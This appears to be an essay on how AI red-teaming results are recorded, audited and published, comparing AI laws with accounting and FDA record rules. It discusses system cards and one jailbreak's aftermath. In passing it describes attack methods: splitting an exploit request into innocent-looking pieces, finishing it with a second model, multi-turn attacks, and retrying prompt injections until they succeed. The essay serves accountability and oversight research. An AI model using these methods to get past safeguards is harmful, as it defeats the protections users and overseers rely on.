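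The company has to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the act gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted reports. The reports also may not include the evidence behind them, so an auditor in 2031 might be able to read that the 2028 tests were satisfactory without being able to check any of them.

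Illinois auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but these developed around financial accounts, and AI safety has few equivalents. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 may help. Under it, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors will check against. Those standards may determine whether the companies must keep their test records.

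The other effort is ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, a technical specification for red teaming from two international standards bodies. It was still a draft in 2025. It could give auditors a common list of what to expect in a test report. But a technical specification is less authoritative than a full international standard, and following one doesn't by itself create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the AI Act.

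### What accountants and drug makers have to keep

Financial auditors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, in which Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. The board's standard on audit documentation, AS 1215, requires the file to be complete enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work to understand what the audit team did and when, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file also has to show who did the work, who reviewed it and on what dates.

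This test suits red teaming well because it sets a goal instead of listing fields. A list can become outdated when attackers start using agents or images, but a tester can always give the file to a competent colleague and ask what is missing. AS 1215 also requires auditors to keep significant information that contradicts their conclusions. For a red-team rate, this would include the script that failed and the response on which two judges disagreed. An auditor's oral explanation may clarify what is in the file, but it can't replace a missing record.

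A 2024 amendment cuts the time auditors have to complete the file from 45 days after the audit report to 14. After that, they may add documents, with the date, the author's name and the reason, but may not remove any. They have to keep the file for seven years. By contrast, the EU Code lets developers wait until the AI Office asks before gathering some of their evidence, such as the reasons for key decisions. That saves work, but a company explaining a decision two years later is more likely to misstate its original reasons in its own favor.

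The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued 21 CFR Part 11 in 1997 to cover electronic records that its other rules require, for example in drug manufacturing. The computer system has to keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change may not hide the earlier entry. The company must keep this trail for at least as long as the record itself and let the FDA inspect it. The company must also validate the system by showing that it works accurately and reliably.

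Part 11 has been difficult to apply. In 2003, after companies complained about the cost, the FDA announced it would use discretion in enforcing several parts of the rule, including those on audit trails and validation, but would still enforce the underlying duties to keep records. Red teamers can learn from this, because automatically logging changes to verdicts and status labels takes little effort, but formally validating every script would discourage the improvisation that finds new attacks.

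The two regimes address different failures. A file could pass the test in AS 1215 even if someone had changed a verdict without recording it before the file closed, while a complete audit trail could still not show why the tester chose those 100 requests.

### The March record under each regime

The table shows how these rules would apply to the March test if the developer had run it on a model large enough for the AI laws to cover, and if the harm had been serious enough. The harm from a phishing guide would probably not be serious enough.

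| Regime | What the rule calls for | How the March record does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Method, scoring, effort, comparison of versions, five samples | Has every input and response, and the judge's instructions | A stronger attack than one script with one attempt per goal; the filters; the same judge for both versions |
| California, and probably New York as amended | A published summary of the assessment and its results | Far more detailed than necessary | Nothing |
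| New York's 2025 text | Enough detail for third parties to repeat the test | Has the script, inputs, settings and snapshot name | The filters |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Whatever the auditor reasonably needs | Has the transcripts and the plan | A link to the promise in the developer's framework that the test was meant to fulfil |
| AS 1215 | A file that an experienced newcomer can follow | Has the method, dates, tester and expert's reasons | A named reviewer for the rate, since the expert read only the 20 marked successes |
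| 21 CFR Part 11 | An automatic history of changes, kept by a validated system | Has signed files with timestamps, and corrects errors by adding records | A log of every edit before signing; J1's measured error rate |

The weakness under the EU Code is the hardest to fix, because better records can't make a light test more demanding. Closing the gaps under the two older regimes would take perhaps a few days. A second person could review the rate by reading a sample of the 80 responses that J1 marked as failures, which would also help measure J1's error.

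Retention periods need as much attention as the contents of the record, because they start at different times. Under the EU Code, the ten years begin when the model goes on the market. If customers were still using version 1 in its eleventh year, the developer could already have deleted the description of its tests. A period that begins when the developer withdraws the model avoids this, but it never begins for an open model that people keep running on their own computers. It would be safer to keep the full record of the March findings while anyone still uses version 1 or relies on a claim derived from the test, and to start the retention period only after that.

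## How much do developers and evaluators publish today?

The laws leave most of the detail to developers, so an outsider usually has to start from the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe the tests run on it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards and found that developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations internally. There were few outside evaluators, several developers used the same ones, and some of the funding came from developers whose models they helped to test.

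### Five recent tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. The table compares three tests from Anthropic's card with OpenAI's short overview of its own results and an outside report on an older model, the *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* by Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software.

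| Test | System tested | Attacks | Success for the attacker | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Final snapshot of Fable 5.1, safeguards on | Up to 400 calls to the model, eight runs per model | Reaching a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, all rerun |
| Anthropic's direct requests | Final snapshot, extra production safeguards off, with and without a system prompt | Single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages | A response that helps with the harm | Four other recent models |
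| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Fable 5.1, safeguards on | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | A working exploit for a known software flaw | Same tasks as for Opus 5 and Fable 5 |
| OpenAI's safety overview | GPT-6 Astra | Difficult requests from real use and from human red teamers | An unsafe answer | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Promptfoo | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 4,229 probes in 43 risk categories | Disallowed output from any probe in a group | A planned second run, reasoning on |

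Anthropic's card describes the system under test well. Unless a section notes otherwise, the results come from the final snapshot, and each section states which safeguards were on. The card also compares model versions carefully. Since its previous report, Anthropic had removed two of the automated attacker's tasks, added seven and adopted a newer grader to catch cheating. It then reran the three older models so that all four had the same tasks and grader.

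The card gives less detail about grading and evidence. The sections on these tests give no measured error rate for the automated graders and no count of the direct requests, and they describe responses without printing them.

The direct requests show why the system prompt belongs in the record. Without one, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.33 per cent of requests, up from 3.06 per cent for Fable 5, a rise well outside the stated margins. On Anthropic's own chat site, with a near-final version of the system prompt, the rates were 0.47 and 0.46 per cent. A business that uses the model without a system prompt therefore gets less reliable refusals than before, at least before any filters, while users of the chat site saw practically no change. A card that gave only one of these pairs would have misled the other group. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*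 makes the general case for reporting both, and found that companies rarely evaluate their models both ways.

The severity of the rise depends on the judge. Fable 5.1 also did worse than Opus 5, and Anthropic traces most of that gap to requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse these requests and then explain how to do something similar more safely. Anthropic's grading was deliberately conservative and counted many of these answers as harmful. If Anthropic published a few transcripts, readers could decide whether they agree with the grading.

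Trajectory Labs' test raises the same problem more sharply. The testers reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted use, because the model had found and patched a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit, and in the other four the testers needed a second, weaker model to complete the exploit. Anthropic therefore reports no end-to-end exploit by Fable 5.1 alone. That may well be right, but an attacker could use two models. Anthropic also expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable 5.1. Someone with the transcripts could test that by giving the same tasks to the second model alone.

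Published results sometimes omit the number of tries too. Another outside company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 200 questions and got useful information for two, or 1 per cent. Anthropic doesn't say how many tries the attacker made per question, so that rate means little.

Anthropic's February system card for Opus 4.6 broke down prompt injection results by product, number of attempts and safeguards, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent. Because Anthropic published rates for both one attempt and 200, readers can infer that some targets must have been much harder than others. If every target had been equally weak and the attempts independent,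 200 attempts would have broken practically all of them.

OpenAI's overview describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios, with fewer needless refusals. The model's system card has a dated change log. Six days after publication, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Because system cards can change after publication, anyone who cites one should save a copy. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker, publishes a hash of each version it detects. It detected a change to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card between 27 August and 2 September, which affected only some links.

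The closest comparison for Google is older and concerns chemical and biological risks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined what three developers included in their reports and what they left out. It counted the reports on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 among the most detailed of spring 2025.

Promptfoo's headline figure is a 78.5 per cent success rate (161 of 205 attacks) for Hydra, a multi-turn strategy. Each attack groups several probes and counts as a success if any of them works. Promptfoo states this rule, so readers should know not to compare the figure with a rate based on one attempt per goal. The run took about half an hour, so a second one with reasoning on would take little effort, and customers who use that setting need it.

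Outside evaluators can also help readers by stating their relationship to the developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluation reports and marks each as a partnership, such as the September report on Claude Opus 5.5, or as done without company involvement, such as the 2025 report on DeepSeek and Qwen models.

### A hundred thousand results

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked for reporting gaps on a far larger scale in *Evaluation Cards*. They combined the records in Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models to get 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists to decide what a report should contain. Their software shows readers what is missing from each result but does not grade anyone.

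The reproducibility test requires only that a result report the temperature and maximum answer length, plus the harness, plan and limits if it evaluates an AI agent. Even so, 96.5 per cent of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of these details, and every agent evaluation lacked both the plan and the limits. An attempt to reproduce a result that passes may still fail, because the test ignores seeds and hardware.

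The benchmarks themselves were also poorly documented. The median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the desired information, equivalent to three of 28 fields. None linked to a plan registered in advance.

Developers appear to report fewer of the details needed to reproduce their results than outsiders do. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both, the outsiders' entries had 16.6 per cent of the reproducibility fields filled in, and the developers' had none. But the database draws on leaderboards, converted test logs and contributors' uploads. It may lack a temperature setting that a developer mentioned in a system card, whereas test logs include their settings automatically. The zero is therefore good evidence that developers don't publish settings in an easily reusable form, but weaker evidence that they don't publish them at all.

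For 98.2 per cent of the pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the threshold does not account for, but a reader who saw only one score would not have known that the scores differed.

Safety benchmarks did better in one respect, since only 0.8 per cent of their results came from the developer alone, compared with 15.1 per cent for agent benchmarks. This probably helps red teaming less than it seems to, because outsiders can't run a developer's private attacks.

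### What companies did about outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence that companies had responded to published findings. Its four authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. They classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks, and 179 findings met a stricter test of significant risk.

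For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate response. Their strict definition required the company to publicly document a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The 154 would therefore include cases where a company fixed a flaw without announcing it or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, as well as cases where it ignored the report.

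The 86 per cent is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how often companies ignored serious findings. The Belfer Center concludes only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

The study also found little trace of government responses, with some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case. It compared evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up. A simpler step that would also help is for developers to include the original finding's identifier when they announce each fix, so that the next study could count fixes instead of guessing at them.

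### One jailbreak, from June to September

The jailbreak that led to the US export controls on Fable 5 is one of the few findings that outsiders can follow over several months. On 9 June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the model with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The US government imposed the export controls three days after the announcement.

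The link between the finding and the order is already uncertain because it rests on Anthropic's inference about which report prompted the order.

More is public about the mitigation. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a filter that detects forbidden requests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique that prompted the controls "in over 99% of cases". This could mean that up to one attempt in 100 gets through, in which case an attacker can keep trying, or that the technique still works for up to one in 100 of attackers' goals.

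Users soon complained that the model had become less capable. In the personal blog *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that an outside benchmarking firm took only a day to work out that the weights were the same and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had announced this fallback in June, but many users evidently didn't connect it with the change they noticed. The fallback can also obscure which model an attack broke. paddo notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful break ran on the fallback model.

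The robustness section of Anthropic's September card reports no rerun of the June jailbreak technique on the later version, Fable 5.1, so readers can't tell whether it would work there. Anthropic does report that Fable 5.1 resists the company's automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 does, and that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for either model. Anthropic defines a critical jailbreak as one that people can easily find and turn into an attack, and that works on many tasks with a very capable model. Since the claim also covers Fable 5, Anthropic evidently doesn't put the June jailbreak in that category.

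A rerun might not settle the June dispute, because Anthropic has since changed the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to help anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs. If the flaws in the dispute were in source code, the same inputs might now produce the same answers without breaking any rule, and a judge applying the September policy would record no success. A useful entry would give the result under both policies and the number of attempts on each version of the model. Anthropic could publish those numbers and keep the inputs private.

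Outsiders have little time to make a simple comparison before a new model version appears. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

### Reasons for publishing less

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the main drawbacks of detailed public reports. These reports take more work to write and review than summaries, and are more likely to expose vulnerabilities, proprietary information or sensitive details of internal systems. The extra work alone is a serious objection when a new model comes out every ten weeks.

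The paper nevertheless recommends that evaluators embedded in companies publish detailed reports at least quarterly, so that readers can judge whether a proposed fix addresses the problem. It also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer stop publication, which might persuade more companies to take part but would also let them suppress adverse findings altogether. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings, access and terms.

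*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full record, including confidential information, to the company and an oversight body. Everyone else would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. This would protect secrets, but the statement's value to outsiders would depend on whether it had to include details such as the number of attempts.

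The developers' reasons justify withholding working attack prompts, dangerous answers and perhaps the details of a filter. But the number of direct requests, the tries per question and a grader's error rate seem hard to misuse. Effort is a better excuse for omitting the error rate, since somebody has to label responses by hand, than for omitting the two counts, which the testing software already has.

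Even published information can be hard to find. Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticises the company for disclosing an extra set of safeguards deep in the card. These safeguards apply to requests about developing frontier language models, and a red teamer who had read only the announcement might have mistaken their effects for ordinary refusals.

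### Unpublished or unrecorded?

When a field is missing, an outsider usually can't tell whether the developer withheld the information or never recorded it. The difference matters because an auditor with the right access can obtain the information only if it was recorded. Reuel and colleagues' software shows the same gap whether the evaluator chose to leave the field out or failed to capture the information.

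In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) cannot tell from the card for Anthropic's newest model what score on the biological tests would have crossed the company's next risk threshold. Anthropic may have a number and keep it private, or may never have set one. Mowshowitz suspects that threshold decisions come down to "vibes".

Redactions can leave the same doubt. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* acknowledges removing some supporting context but doesn't publicly mark each omission. A reader who finds a thinly supported claim there can't tell whether support was removed or was always thin.

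Readers can sometimes guess whether a missing detail was withheld or never measured. Trajectory Labs' transcripts existed at least until the summer, when Anthropic reviewed them. The temperature of a test is probably in a log, since tools such as Inspect save it automatically. A missing error rate for a judge more likely means that nobody measured it, because that takes deliberate work. Developers could replace these guesses with facts by marking each empty field "withheld" or "not measured".
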